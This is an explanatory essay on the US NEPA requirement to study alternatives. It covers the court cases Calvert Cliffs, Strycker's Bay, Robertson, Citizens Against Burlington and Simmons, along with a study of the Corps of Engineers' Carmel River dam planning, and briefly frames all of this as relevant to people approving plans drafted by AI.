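# The duty to consider alternatives in US environmental review, and what a similar duty could do for AI planners

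## What the law requires and how courts check it

In many public decisions, one party drafts the options and another formally chooses among them. The drafter can steer the result, because a decision-maker can hardly choose an option that nobody has written down, and an ordinary option looks good between two bad ones. The same problem arises when an AI system draws up a plan and a person approves it.

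The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their proposals, and the alternatives, before they act. It covers agencies' own projects, such as dams, and projects they permit or fund, such as a private ski resort on national forest land.

Agency staff or their consultants usually write the study, and a senior official signs the decision. Since 2023, the U.S. Code has required the agency in charge of a review to have procedures that let a project's sponsor write the study. A company that wants a permit may therefore draft the options against which officials will judge its project. The agency must supervise the work, evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for its contents.

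### Three levels of review

A federal agency need not do an environmental study when its action is not final, when a study would clearly and fundamentally conflict with another law, or when the agency has no discretion to take environmental factors into account. For other actions, the depth of the study depends on how large an effect the agency expects.

A categorical exclusion is a class of actions that an agency has judged normally too minor to need individual study. Highway officials can treat a new bicycle lane this way. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, points out that excluded actions are still subject to NEPA. The agency needs only minimal documentation, however, and normally compares no alternatives. Congress has also written some exclusions into statutes.

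When no exclusion applies, and the agency either expects no significant effect or does not know whether there will be one, it prepares an environmental assessment (EA), a short public document. The agency then either issues a finding of no significant impact, which ends the review, or concludes that a full study is necessary.

An agency must issue the full study, an environmental impact statement (EIS), when its action has a "reasonably foreseeable significant effect" on the human environment. In deciding between an EA and an EIS, officials may use any reliable data they have. They must do new research only if it is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and the cost and time are not unreasonable.

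Most reviews never reach the level of an EIS, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency has to do much less to compare options if it can fit a project under an exclusion or find that the project's effects are not significant.

### The clauses on alternatives

In 1970 Congress required the responsible official to report in an EIS on "alternatives to the proposed action". In June 2023 it replaced that phrase with a longer clause, which requires an EIS to cover "a reasonable range of alternatives" that are "technically and economically feasible, and meet the purpose and need of the proposal" (42 U.S.C. 4332(2)(C)(iii)). Each condition gives the agency a ground for leaving an option out, though officials had long dropped impractical options under the older wording.

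The 2023 clause also added the no-action alternative, the option of not doing what the agency proposes, to the text of the Act. The agency must analyse any negative environmental effects of not acting. The clause does not require it to analyse the environmental benefits of leaving a place alone. Those have to be found by comparing no action with the proposal, whose effects an EIS must report anyway.

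A separate duty, as old as the Act, applies even when no EIS is required. Whenever a proposal involves "unresolved conflicts concerning alternative uses of available resources", the agency must "study, develop, and describe appropriate alternatives". This resource-conflict clause is now at 4332(2)(H), but Congress has moved it twice, so older opinions cite it as (D) or (E). EAs discuss alternatives because of this clause. The Environmental Protection Agency's *National Environmental Policy Act Review Process* lists alternatives among the usual contents of an EA and cites the clause under its earlier letter. A project with modest effects can therefore still need a comparison of options if people disagree about what to do with the land.

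In 2023 Congress added another provision, 4332(2)(F), which requires agencies to study, develop and describe "technically and economically feasible alternatives". Congress did not tie this duty to any particular document, and it is unclear what the duty adds to the resource-conflict clause.

These are the clauses as they stood in March 2026. On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed a permitting law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which CBS News, in *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill*, called the biggest overhaul of the permitting process in decades. Press accounts describe narrower reviews and tighter limits on lawsuits. The limits on lawsuits directly affect what a court can do about a bad study.

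### How an agency builds the alternatives chapter

From the late 1970s until 2025, federal agencies wrote EISs under one set of rules from the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body that NEPA created. Those rules, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), called the alternatives chapter "the heart of the environmental impact statement". Courts have also called it the "heart" and the "linchpin", according to a law review article by Kanatas and Smith. Since CEQ rescinded its rules, agencies have worked from their own procedures. NEPA still calls for a statement of purpose and need, a range of alternatives and a no-action option.

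The project behind the U.S. Supreme Court case *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) illustrates the steps. In 1978 a company called Methow Recreation applied for a permit to run a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a 6,000-foot mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service prepared an EIS with state and county officials. The final version, from 1984, had almost 150 pages and 12 appendices.

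The agency begins by stating the purpose and need for the action. The statute excludes any option that does not meet that purpose. The Forest Service described its purpose as evaluating the potential for skiing at Sandy Butte and helping to decide whether to permit downhill skiing on about 3,900 acres. Keeping the mountain as wilderness would not have served that purpose. Congress was considering that option at the time, and the Forest Service held back its final EIS until Congress had left Sandy Butte out of the new wilderness areas.

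The agency next draws up a long list of alternatives. It publishes a notice of intent in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and must invite comments on alternatives as well as on effects. During this stage, which agencies call scoping, the public and other government bodies can suggest options the agency had not thought of.

The agency then screens the list, checking whether engineers could build each option, whether it makes economic sense and whether it meets the purpose and need. The former CEQ rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Alternatives including the proposed action*, required agencies to "rigorously explore" all reasonable alternatives and briefly explain why they eliminated others, which let outsiders see what was dropped and why. In the Sandy Butte case, the biggest screening step came long before the EIS. A 1970 Forest Service study, which Congress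 had called for, found that Sandy Butte had the highest potential of any site in the state for a major downhill resort. The EIS, published fourteen years later, compared different amounts of development on that mountain.

The agency studies in detail the options that survive screening and compares their effects. The Forest Service examined five levels of development, from no action to a ski area with 16 lifts and room for 10,500 skiers at a time. For each level it looked at water, soil, wildlife, air quality, traffic, population and the market for skiing, among other things.

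The no-action alternative serves as the baseline, and it can include environmental damage that would happen without the project. The Forest Service predicted that private building in the valley would push air quality below state standards even without a resort, mostly through wood smoke, unless local government intervened. The resort would add more smoke with each level of development. Comparing the resort with the valley's present condition, instead of with the no-action forecast, would have attributed all of the damage to the resort rather than only the increase.

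At some point the agency names the option it prefers. The later wording of the CEQ rule, in FindLaw's copy of *Alternatives including the proposed action*, required it to do so in the draft if it had a preference by then, and in the final version in nearly all cases. The Forest Service recommended the second-highest level, which again had 16 lifts, with room for 8,200 skiers. Whatever the staff intended, listing a larger resort allowed them to present this one as less than the maximum.

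The draft then goes out for comment, for at least 45 days according to the EPA's outline of April 2025. In the Methow Valley, the most serious objection came from the state's Department of Game, which estimated that more than 30,000 mule deer lived in the area most likely to be affected and that the herd could shrink by more than half. The Forest Service put the possible loss at 15 percent. It kept its own figure in the final EIS, but it summarised the state's view beside it in the main text and stressed how uncertain any estimate was.

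The process ends with a record of decision, generally no sooner than 30 days after the final EIS. In it the agency explains its choice, describes the alternatives it considered and sets out any plans to limit the damage. The former CEQ rules also required the agency to identify the environmentally preferable option in the record, even if it had chosen a different one. On 5 July 1984 the Regional Forester, the official with authority over the permit, decided to issue it, as the EIS recommended.

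### The hard look

NEPA contains no right to sue, so opponents of a decision sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies act and how judges review them. Under that act, a court must set aside an agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance ...". When the complaint concerns an environmental study, judges apply this standard by asking whether the agency took a "hard look" at the consequences before it acted.

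In 1970 it was not obvious that courts would check whether agencies had complied with the Act. It contains no penalties, and an agency could have attached the new paperwork to decisions it made in the old way. The D.C. Circuit settled the question in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1971). The Atomic Energy Commission licensed nuclear power stations, including one under construction at Calvert Cliffs on Chesapeake Bay. *Calvert Cliffs* (1971), an article in the magazine Resources, reported that the Commission had evaluated only the effects of radiation until shortly before the case.

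The Commission's new rules required its staff to write an environmental analysis, but the board that held the licensing hearing could ignore it unless someone at the hearing raised an environmental issue. The judges found that this fell short of the Act. In the *Calvert Cliffs* opinion, they wrote that an agency may not "simply sit back, like an umpire, and resolve adversary contentions". It must consider the environment on its own initiative at every stage, including those after the staff's recommendation.

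The court placed the duty to examine the matter on the body that decides, as well as on the people who write the report. This is the most useful part of the case for anyone who worries about the power of drafters, because a board that only settles disputes between its own staff and the objectors who turn up will never weigh an option that neither side mentions.

The judges also rejected a rule that limited the Commission's independent review to environmental issues no other public body regulated. Under *Calvert Cliffs*, NEPA requires the agency to weigh the benefits against the environmental harm anew in each case, and to consider alternatives that would change the balance. The court sent the rules back to the Commission to be rewritten. *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971), in the Environmental Law Reporter, described the ruling as notice to every federal agency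 and the standard as "strict adherence to each procedural step".

To decide whether an agency took a hard look, judges ask whether it examined the important effects, dealt with serious objections and gave reasons that follow from what it found. Under a rule of reason, they require only a reasonable amount of discussion, so an agency need not study every conceivable option. The standard can be forgiving. In the Sandy Butte case, the magistrate who first heard the claim said that merely listing measures to reduce the damage would generally be inadequate. He then upheld the EIS because it contained more than a list, though "not much more".

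### Why an agency may choose the more harmful option

Soon after *Calvert Cliffs*, judges had to decide whether they could also reject a choice because the agency had given the environment too little weight. The Supreme Court answered that question in *Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen* (1980), a dispute over an apartment building.

In the 1960s New York City and the federal Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) were renewing twenty blocks of Manhattan's Upper West Side. Their plan called for 70 percent middle-income and 30 percent low-income housing. In 1969 local agencies concluded that the area needed more low-income homes, and the city then chose Site 30, a plot planned for middle-income housing, for a tower of 160 low-income units. A nearby school sued, and some residents joined the suit. They argued, among other things, that HUD had not considered other sites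 for the tower.

The federal appeals court in New York agreed with them in 1975. The judges held that HUD did not need an EIS but that the resource-conflict clause still applied, and that HUD's consideration of alternatives had been "either highly limited or nonexistent". They told HUD to write a statement of the alternatives, with the facts and reasons for and against each.

HUD did so in a 1977 report, which drew on a city study of nine other locations. The city had found none of them acceptable. HUD admitted that the study might not have covered every possibility, but it accepted the conclusion that moving the project would delay it by at least two years, and it kept the project at Site 30.

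The appeals court conceded that HUD had now considered alternatives, but held that delay could not be the overriding factor and that environmental concerns, such as crowding low-income housing into one area, deserved "determinative weight". On 7 January 1980 the Supreme Court reversed the decision without hearing argument. The majority wrote that once an agency has followed NEPA's procedures, a court's only role is to make sure the agency "has considered the environmental consequences". Judges may not tell the agency how much those consequences should count. Two years earlier, in a case about nuclear power, the Court had described NEPA's duties as "essentially procedural", and it now applied that description to an agency's choice among options.

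Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, citing HUD's own report, which called another plot, Site 9, superior to Site 30 for the social environment. Site 30 would put 68 percent of the area's public housing units on a single crosstown line. HUD's only stated reason for rejecting Site 9 was the two-year delay. Marshall thought that deciding whether an agency took a hard look includes asking whether delay alone can justify rejecting an option the agency itself calls better. He objected to limiting judges to the "essentially mindless task" of checking that the agency had considered something it might in effect have decided to ignore.

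The two sides were closer than their tone suggests. The majority said in a footnote that a full hearing might have been warranted if the appeals court had found HUD's decision arbitrary. HUD conceded that an agency that gave environmental values little or no weight might be acting arbitrarily. The justices disagreed about whether a court may review the weight an agency gives to a harm it has openly acknowledged. Marshall's position has some force, because a drafter who knows that any stated reason will do can put the better option in the report and dismiss it in a sentence. The majority also had reason to worry that a judge who decides how many years of delay a better site is worth has taken over the housing department's job.

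Nine years later the Court returned to the question in *Robertson*, this time unanimously. The appeals court for the western states had held that the Forest Service could not permit a resort on Sandy Butte without a worked-out plan to limit the harm to deer and air. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an EIS must discuss such measures in enough detail for readers to judge the harm, but that NEPA does not oblige the agency to adopt them. In the opinion's best-known phrase, NEPA prohibits "uninformed" rather than "unwise" action. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that, with a proper study in hand, the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if that meant losing "15 percent, 50 percent, or even 100 percent" of the deer herd.

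The U.S. Supreme Court expected the procedure to change outcomes. The Court reasoned that a study informs officials before they commit money, and warns the public and other governments that can act on the warning. In the Methow Valley, the county controlled zoning and wood stoves, so it could do more than the Forest Service to protect deer and air quality. Justice Stevens wrote that these procedures were "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision", but cited no evidence for this. For the related claim that the Act would put pressure on agencies, he cited a senator's remarks from 1969.

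Under NEPA alone, an agency may choose a more harmful option if it has studied a less harmful one, described it fairly and given a reason for its choice. Some other federal laws restrict which option an agency may choose, including those on filling wetlands and building roads through parks.

### What a court can order

A court that finds a study inadequate can send the matter back to the agency with instructions to do the missing work, as the appeals court did in 1975 when it asked HUD for a statement of alternatives. It can also set aside the approval that rested on the study. Until recently it could also issue an injunction, an order that stops work in the meantime. Under NEPA, it cannot choose the option itself or require the agency to choose a better one. HUD's second report reached the same conclusion as its first decision, and the Supreme Court let that stand.

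A victory in court has therefore mostly brought delay and disclosure. According to a law journal comment, *NEPA, Tipping and the Siting of Low-Income Public Housing*, an injunction blocked the Upper West Side tower from 1975 until the Supreme Court's ruling. That was longer than the two-year delay HUD had given as its reason for not moving the building. Opponents of a project can use such a delay to bargain for changes or to wait until the money runs out, whether or not the agency overlooked a good alternative.

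The permitting law of December 2026 greatly reduces these powers. Mint, in *What's in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump's Desk*, reported that challengers will have 150 days to file a NEPA claim, down from six years, and that courts may no longer issue injunctions or cancel permits and approvals. On that description, a judge could still find that an agency had skipped an obvious alternative and presumably ask for a corrected study, but the permit would remain valid and the builder could keep building while the agency wrote it.

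## The Carmel River dam study, where alternatives were written up after the choice

A judge who reviews an environmental study sees the finished document and the agency's file. These do not always show whether officials compared the options before choosing one or wrote the comparison afterward.

In *NEPA and the Consideration of Alternatives* (1976), Randolph and Ortolano, two civil engineers at Stanford University, studied how planners considered alternatives to a proposed dam on the Carmel River in California. The planners worked for the San Francisco District of the US Army Corps of Engineers, the branch of the army that plans and builds many federal dams and flood defences. Randolph and Ortolano interviewed the Corps staff who ran the dam study, wildlife officials, county officials and the local water company. They also read internal reports, transcripts of public meetings and letters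 from other agencies. Their account runs from December 1970, when the Corps began its study, to February 1976. They had already written about a dam that the Corps had largely planned before 1970, in *Effect of NEPA on the Corps of Engineers' New Melones Project*. The Carmel study began after NEPA took effect, so the Act could have influenced even the earliest decisions.

A study of one project in one district cannot show how common a pattern is. The Corps had not finished its EIS when the article appeared, so the authors could judge only how the district planned. Some of their most striking findings rest on what one or two officials told them. Ortolano also had a connection to the district's work, since its main environmental paper relied heavily on a 1973 report he had edited. The evidence for the order of events is stronger, because it comes mostly from dated reports and a newspaper account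 of a public hearing.

### How the district settled on a dam

The Carmel River runs 35 miles and reaches the Pacific just south of Carmel-by-the-Sea. In the 1960s developers built houses and shops on its flood plain, and a flood in 1969 did more damage than a larger one had in 1958. Water was also running short. In May 1973 the state's utility regulator barred the main supplier, the California American Water Company, from extending its pipes to most new developments. Many residents on the Carmel side wanted to limit growth, and any large new water supply would make growth easier.

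Within the district, a study manager decided which options the specialists would examine and passed their results from one group to another. An environmental coordinator from a different branch wrote the environmental reports. Most of the specialists worked separately and answered the questions the manager gave them.

A Corps study was supposed to begin with several kinds of solution, develop the feasible ones and show them to local people without a recommendation. The head of planning told Randolph and Ortolano that the district had considered all the alternatives, but the two researchers found that it had studied dams for more than three years before doing serious work on anything else.

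The district formed its view early, at a public meeting in March 1971. Residents objected to reshaping the river channel, and a county official testified that people in the valley had not applied the county's rules against building on the flood plain. The district used his testimony as a reason not to look closely at non-structural measures, such as zoning, insurance and flood warnings, which reduce flood damage without dams or levees. The district also learned that the water company was planning its own dam, which the company then postponed to see what the Corps would offer. In August 1971 the district wrote that a dam and reservoir appeared to be the most practical plan.

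These were sensible considerations in 1971, since the Corps had no power to zone land and landowners had already persuaded the county not to. But the Flood Disaster Protection Act of 1973 changed the politics. A flood-prone community that did not control building on its flood plain now stood to lose federal aid there. Randolph and Ortolano expected this to put considerable pressure on the county to adopt zoning, unless an upstream reservoir controlled the floods. Building the dam would therefore have removed much of the pressure to adopt zoning, the main alternative to the dam.

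From 1971 to 1973 the district's engineers, geologists and economists compared five dam sites. They found active faults at one and judged three others uneconomic, which left San Clemente, just downstream from an existing dam of the same name. In a preliminary report in April 1973, the district proposed to concentrate on San Clemente and promised to study other kinds of solution later. In June the head of planning told a public hearing that the district was "prepared to recommend" a dam there. An agency may state a preference while it studies other options, but courts can object if it has already committed itself.

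The environmental working paper came out in August 1973, two months after that announcement. The regional office above the district required this paper before the EIS, and the draft EIS was not due for more than two years. The Corps had done more than the Council on Environmental Quality asked of agencies at the time, but the paper still came too late to affect the choice of site.

The working paper compared four dam sites and no action. It described the direct effects of each reservoir but included almost nothing about the effects of the growth that the extra water would allow. The district sent out 74 copies and received 14 replies. About half of the agencies that replied did little more than acknowledge the paper. Six respondents, including the Environmental Protection Agency, the US Forest Service and two local residents, objected that the range of options was too narrow. Respondents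 suggested alternatives including zoning the flood plain, bringing in water from elsewhere and removing obstacles to the river's flow.

For the next eight months the district kept working on dams, mostly on detailed designs for San Clemente. The environmental coordinator told the study manager that comments from the federal wildlife bureau and others might justify a closer look at flood-plain management. The coordinator said the manager "brushed off" the suggestions.

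### The reviewer who asked for other options

In April 1974 the district presented its progress to the South Pacific Division, the Corps's regional office. The Division official who monitored the study criticised its focus on reservoirs. He told the district to prepare a wider set of options, including changes to the river channel and non-structural measures, before holding another public meeting.

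He told Randolph and Ortolano that NEPA's goals had been one of several reasons for his request, but that the Principles and Standards, planning rules issued by the federal Water Resources Council, had prompted it much more directly. The council, which coordinated water planning, described them in a press release, *New Principles and Standards Published by Water Resources Council* (1973), as "a marked departure" from earlier planning. They made environmental quality an objective of federal water projects alongside economic development. Planners now had to draw up an Environmental Quality alternative, designed to serve the environment, as well as a plan designed for economic benefit.

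The Council published these rules in September 1973, after the district had announced its preference for San Clemente, so the district can hardly be blamed for not following them earlier. But it continued for another seven months without the option the rules called for, until someone with authority over its work asked for that option.

The district then had until December 1974 to produce the missing options. A new study manager had engineers look at levees along the whole flood plain, levees around existing buildings only, and a combination of levees and a dam. Costs exceeded benefits in all three cases. The environmental coordinator had meant to expand the EIS's discussion of levees, but he admitted that he "skimped" on them once the economic results were in. An archaeological survey of the whole river basin would have cost $45,000, so the district also narrowed that work, paying $9,000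 for a survey of only the area the San Clemente reservoir would flood. The consultant warned in the report that this study would not satisfy NEPA by itself.

The coordinator and his colleagues, who were given the Environmental Quality alternative, proposed flood-plain zoning with insurance, measures such as flood-proofing and warnings for existing buildings, and a new water intake at the river's mouth, which would leave more water in the river in summer. The study manager sent the plan back because it provided no new water. By 1976 the plan had become a combination of levees in particular places, zoning and imported water.

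The public did not see any version of the Environmental Quality plan at the December 1974 meeting. The district's brochure described the San Clemente dam in detail but presented the non-structural option as little more than a list of possible measures. The coordinator had been working on the Environmental Quality plan and had no time to write the summary of environmental effects that Corps rules required for the meeting. Of the 77 people who answered a questionnaire there, 46 percent favoured the dam, 25 percent favoured non-structural measures, and 27 percent wanted no federal project or something else. The respondents were not a random sample of residents, and the dam had been described to them in much more detail than the non-structural option. The county's governing board then asked the Corps to complete its report on the dam.

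### What NEPA changed

Randolph and Ortolano divide the planning into three tasks: setting the range of options, ranking them, and designing the preferred one. Of the three, NEPA influenced design the most at Carmel.

Work on the EIS did not affect the range of alternatives. The study manager picked the options and the coordinator analysed them. The coordinator could have proposed others while writing the alternatives chapter but did not, and the district had no procedure for bringing what he learned into the manager's decisions. NEPA affected the range only indirectly, through the Division official who had its goals in mind when he objected.

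The working paper did produce facts that bore on the ranking. For example, the Forest Service pointed out that two of the reservoirs would flood parts of a wilderness area and would need the President's approval. The study manager took this as further support for San Clemente. The information might have changed the ranking if he had still been undecided, but he already favoured San Clemente and had no reason to look for facts against it.

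The district chose the size of the San Clemente dam entirely on economic grounds, although the size would determine how much water the area had for growth. The Corps's dam would have raised the area's supply from about 22,200 to 58,200 acre-feet a year. An acre-foot is the water needed to cover an acre one foot deep. Under a regional forecast, demand in 2000 would be 23,500 acre-feet.

The difference arose partly because the economists valued the water at the cost of the cheapest single-purpose reservoir that could supply the same amount. Suppose, in simplified form, that a reservoir with storage *q* costs C(*q*), and the Corps adds flood storage *f* to it. The water is then worth C(*q*) and the dam costs C(*q* + *f*), so the net benefit is the value of the flood protection minus [C(*q* + *f*) − C(*q*)]. If each extra unit of storage costs less in a larger dam, the added cost of the flood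 storage shrinks as *q* grows, and the net benefit keeps rising. Randolph and Ortolano note that the method will always favour the largest dam when there are such economies of scale. It also did not require anyone to show that people would need the water.

NEPA had a clearer effect on measures to limit the damage. State and federal wildlife agencies asked for land to replace lost habitat, a hatchery for steelhead trout and minimum flows below the dam. They also asked the Corps to send water for other areas down the natural riverbed and collect it near the mouth. The Corps put nearly all of this into its plan. An older law already required it to consult these agencies, but officials on both sides said it had become more responsive since NEPA. One experienced state wildlife official guessed that, without the Act, the Corps would probably have included land, flows and perhaps a hatchery, but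 would have been less willing to move the intake downstream. A questionnaire sent to all Corps districts, cited in the paper, suggested that NEPA had similar effects on mitigation elsewhere.

These measures were good for the fish, and they also made the dam easier to accept. At the December 1974 meeting, the state wildlife department said non-structural measures would be best for fish and wildlife, but it would find the dam acceptable if the Corps adopted all its recommendations.

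### Alternatives to a problem and alternatives to a proposal

Randolph and Ortolano observed that people in the Corps used the word "alternatives" in two senses. During planning, it meant the different ways to reduce flood damage and supply water. When the same people wrote an EIS, they used it for what the agency could do instead of the project it had in mind. The district began its analysis for the alternatives chapter only after it had tentatively chosen San Clemente. The chapter was meant to tell reviewers and decision-makers about other options, and the planners did not expect to learn anything from it.

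The wording of NEPA at the time, "alternatives to the proposed action", allowed this reading. The reading also affects which options look good. The San Clemente dam was meant to control floods and supply water, so an option that did only one looked incomplete beside it. Zoning would have addressed the flood problem but not the water supply, and the study manager rejected the first Environmental Quality plan for that reason. If he had started from the two problems separately, he could have paired zoning with imported water much sooner. California's forestry agency had suggested both in its comments on the working paper.

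A comparison written after the planners have chosen can still help whoever has to approve the project. The county board was going to decide among the Corps's plan, the water company's smaller dam and other sources of water, so a full account of the options the Corps had passed over would have been useful to it. But a fair comparison requires someone to develop the other options far enough, and by December 1974 the district had not done so.

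Randolph and Ortolano wanted the two sets of alternatives to be the same. That would require planners to keep the range open longer and environmental staff to help draw it up from the beginning. They admitted that the procedure could be "quite useless" with a study manager who did not want the information. Their own evidence suggests that review from outside the study group matters more than how its members work together. The range at Carmel widened after someone with authority over the district, who had not chosen the dam, asked for a specific kind of option.

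### What became of the dam and the rule

An appendix to the Monterey Peninsula Water Management District's *Supplemental Draft Environmental Impact Report/Statement II* (1993) dates the finished feasibility report to May 1981. That year the Corps kept its preference for San Clemente and rejected two other dam sites, according to the District's table *Alternatives Considered but Eliminated from Detailed Study*. The same table records that the Corps later abandoned its large San Clemente reservoir for lack of community support, but does not explain why support was lacking. Cost may have been one reason, since under the 1974 plan local people would have had to repay $52.6 million of the $59.5 million total.

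The rule that had widened the range did not last either. After a controversial attempt to make the Council's standards enforceable, the Reagan administration replaced them in 1983 with guidelines that did not bind agencies (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Planners must still identify the plan with the greatest net economic benefit, according to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' policy pamphlet *EP 1165-2-1*. The guidelines no longer specify what the other plans must be. Planners report environmental effects in a separate account but need not design an option around environmental quality.

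## Toledo's airport and the purpose statement that decides which options count

On the Carmel River, a study manager rejected flood-plain zoning because it met only one of the project's two aims. The statement of purpose and need in an EIS can exclude options in the same way. Officials write that statement themselves, often using information from the permit applicant. The leading case on how narrow they can make it concerns the airport in Toledo, Ohio.

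### A cargo hub for Burlington

Burlington Air Express flew its freight planes from an old hangar at Baer Field, an airport in Fort Wayne, Indiana. In 1987 it began looking for a permanent hub. It considered seventeen sites in four states and picked Toledo Express Airport. The Toledo-Lucas County Port Authority badly wanted the business. More than fifty large companies had left the area in recent years, and the Authority expected the hub to bring over a thousand jobs and almost $68 million a year to the local economy after three years. The Authority planned to build a warehouse and a ramp for cargo planes, and later a longer runway.

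Oak Openings, a park with a rare oak savanna and a tents-only campground, is half a mile from the airport. Night flights would raise the noise at the campground by 10 to 15 decibels. Nearby residents formed a group called Citizens Against Burlington.

The Port Authority needed approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and hired a consulting firm, Coffman Associates, which wrote most of the EIS. The final version, from May 1990, described five options: the Port Authority's plan, other layouts at Toledo Express, other ways of routing planes there, other airports in and outside the Toledo area, and no action. The FAA studied only the Port Authority's plan and the no-action option in detail. It approved the plan in July, and the neighbours sued, arguing that the FAA should also have studied keeping the hub in Fort Wayne.

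### What each added clause removes

The options in this table come from the Toledo case. The wording of the purposes is invented, to show how the screening works.

| Purpose of the action | Options that meet it |
|---|---|
| Provide a permanent hub for Burlington | Toledo Express, four other Toledo-area airports, Fort Wayne, perhaps Peoria |
| Provide a permanent hub for Burlington in the Toledo area | Toledo Express, four other Toledo-area airports |
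| Provide a permanent hub for Burlington in the Toledo area, in time for its planned move | Toledo Express |

An option must satisfy every clause of the purpose statement, so a new clause can shorten the list of options but never lengthen it. The preferred option always stays on the list, because each clause describes something it already offers. Each clause looks reasonable by itself, since a city wants jobs within its own area and a company wants to move on schedule. The FAA gave reasons of this kind. It rejected the other Toledo-area airports partly because expanding them would take longer than Burlington could wait, and it dropped the other layouts at Toledo Express because of cost and technical problems.

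The law requires the study to include the no-action option, even though doing nothing would not meet any version of the purpose. The official who signs the decision then compares a plan that achieves the goal with an option that cannot.

### Why the majority accepted two options

In *Citizens Against Burlington, Inc. v. Busey* (1991), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the FAA's choice of which options to consider. Judge Clarence Thomas, who joined the Supreme Court later that year, wrote the majority opinion.

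He began by explaining why the list needs some limit. If a utility asks to build a nuclear reactor in Vernon, Vermont, people could suggest a reactor in Texas or hydropower from Quebec, and studying every such idea would be useless. An agency therefore has to discuss only reasonable options, and an option is reasonable only if it does what the action is meant to do. A reactor in northern New York might do equally well if the goal is to supply New England with electricity, but it would be a much poorer substitute if the goal is also to create jobs in Vernon.

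Under Thomas's reasoning, the agency sets the goals and judges ask only whether those goals are reasonable. The agency may not make them so narrow that only one option could meet them and the EIS becomes "a foreordained formality", or so broad that the list of options never ends. When it is deciding on someone else's application, it should take the applicant's needs and goals into account. It should also consider what Congress has told it to do, which Thomas thought was perhaps more important.

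Congress had told the FAA to encourage cargo hubs but left airlines to choose where to put them. The Port Authority wanted to revive Toledo. Thomas concluded that the FAA had reasonably defined its goal as launching a cargo hub in Toledo to help the city's economy. A hub in Fort Wayne would not achieve that.

This can fit Thomas's own rule even though only one option survived, because his full sentence forbids only "unreasonably" narrow goals and counts only options "in the agency's power". The FAA could approve or refuse the Toledo plan, but it could not build a hub in Fort Wayne. An agency that only grants permits has few options in its power, so the rule as worded gives little protection against a narrow purpose.

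The neighbours had relied on *Van Abbema v. Fornell* (1986), in which another appeals court told agencies to look for other ways of reaching a project's "general goal". Thomas asked how anyone could tell a general goal from a specific one, and who would decide. He objected that judges who decided this would be taking over the agency's job.

Kirsch and Rippy (1991), in *Defining the Scope of Alternatives in an EIS After Citizens Against Burlington*, argued that Thomas had done that. They wrote that the EIS mentioned economic growth only as a benefit of the project, and that neither the FAA nor the parties' briefs had named it as a goal. The EIS described the purpose as reviewing the airport's design for safety and efficiency and carrying out the FAA's duty to help establish cargo hubs. Neither aim rules out Fort Wayne. If this account is right, the court upheld a purpose that the agency had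 never quite stated.

The FAA lost on one point, the handling of its consultant. The CEQ rules required the agency to choose the consultant itself and to have the firm disclose any stake in the project. The Port Authority had chosen Coffman, and the firm had not signed the disclosure. Coffman had also begun a noise study for the Port Authority, and the size of that job would depend on whether the airport expanded. The court ordered the FAA to obtain the disclosure and deal with any conflict it revealed, but let construction continue.

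### Buckley's dissent

Judge James Buckley agreed that Toledo might be the only suitable site, but he objected that nobody could know, because the FAA had accepted Burlington's claim without checking it.

He gave a good deal of evidence. Burlington's consultants had written a confidential report on the sites, but the EIS did not summarise it or disclose whether the FAA had seen it. The consultants told the FAA that their overall business judgement favoured Toledo, but never claimed that the other sites were unworkable. Burlington admitted that it would have preferred to stay in Fort Wayne, which had failed to put together a competitive funding package. In April 1990 Fort Wayne's airport authority wrote that it could probably match Toledo's terms, and Burlington replied that it would turn to Fort Wayne if the Toledo plan ran into trouble. These letters were not in the file when the FAA prepared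 the EIS, but commenters pointed to press reports of new talks. When the FAA asked Burlington about them, its chief executive wrote that the company had no "existing viable alternative" to Toledo, and the FAA left the EIS unchanged.

Buckley thought the FAA should have shown "a degree of skepticism" toward statements from a company that stood to gain. He also rejected the argument that studying Fort Wayne would mean telling an airline where to go. The FAA could refuse to approve the Toledo plan, and the comparison was supposed to help it decide whether to refuse.

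He found the EIS's treatment of the no-action option slanted too. It counted the jobs Toledo would forgo without the project but not the jobs Fort Wayne would lose with it. Burlington's payroll was $8 million in Fort Wayne and would start at $9 million in Toledo, so most of Toledo's gain would be Fort Wayne's loss. The majority answered in a footnote that the FAA would then have to trace the effects on every city Burlington had considered. That objection is fair for Peoria but weaker for Fort Wayne, where Burlington already employed people.

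Much of the disagreement was about whose project it was. The Port Authority wanted jobs in Toledo, so a hub in Indiana would not have helped it. Burlington wanted a hub, and Toledo was one place to put it. Thomas took the Port Authority's point of view. Buckley thought Burlington was plainly the dominant partner and had shaped the project from the start.

### One reservoir for two water users

The court that decided *Van Abbema*, the Seventh Circuit, also ruled in *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (1997). In 1989 the city of Marion, Illinois, asked the Corps for a permit to dam Sugar Creek. The lake would flood about a square mile and a half and supply 8.9 million gallons of water a day, more than five times what the city was using. Marion would sell some of the water to the Lake of Egypt Water District, which had 15,000 rural customers.

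The Corps first decided that the dam would have no significant effect on the environment, although it expected the lake to wipe out two species living in the creek. A federal judge cancelled the permit and ordered a full EIS. He also pointed out that the Corps had never asked why both users needed the same source of water. The Corps prepared the EIS, again considered only single sources that could supply both, and reissued the permit in 1996.

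The Seventh Circuit struck it down. The judges reasoned that Marion and the Water District shared a problem but did not necessarily need the same solution. One reservoir was perhaps, "even probably," the best answer, but the Corps had never tested the idea. The opponents had suggested connecting Marion's treatment plant to an existing pipeline from another reservoir, Rend Lake. The pipeline was seven miles from the plant, while Sugar Creek was twelve. Marion replied that two projects would cost more than one, but the judges found no figures to support this.

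The opinion quoted Buckley's dissent and openly disagreed with *Busey*. It also cited the Corps's regulations, which required its staff to use independent judgement in defining a project's purpose, from the public's point of view as well as the applicant's. The Corps had never explicitly stated the single-source purpose, so the trial judge had to infer it from the options the Corps had studied.

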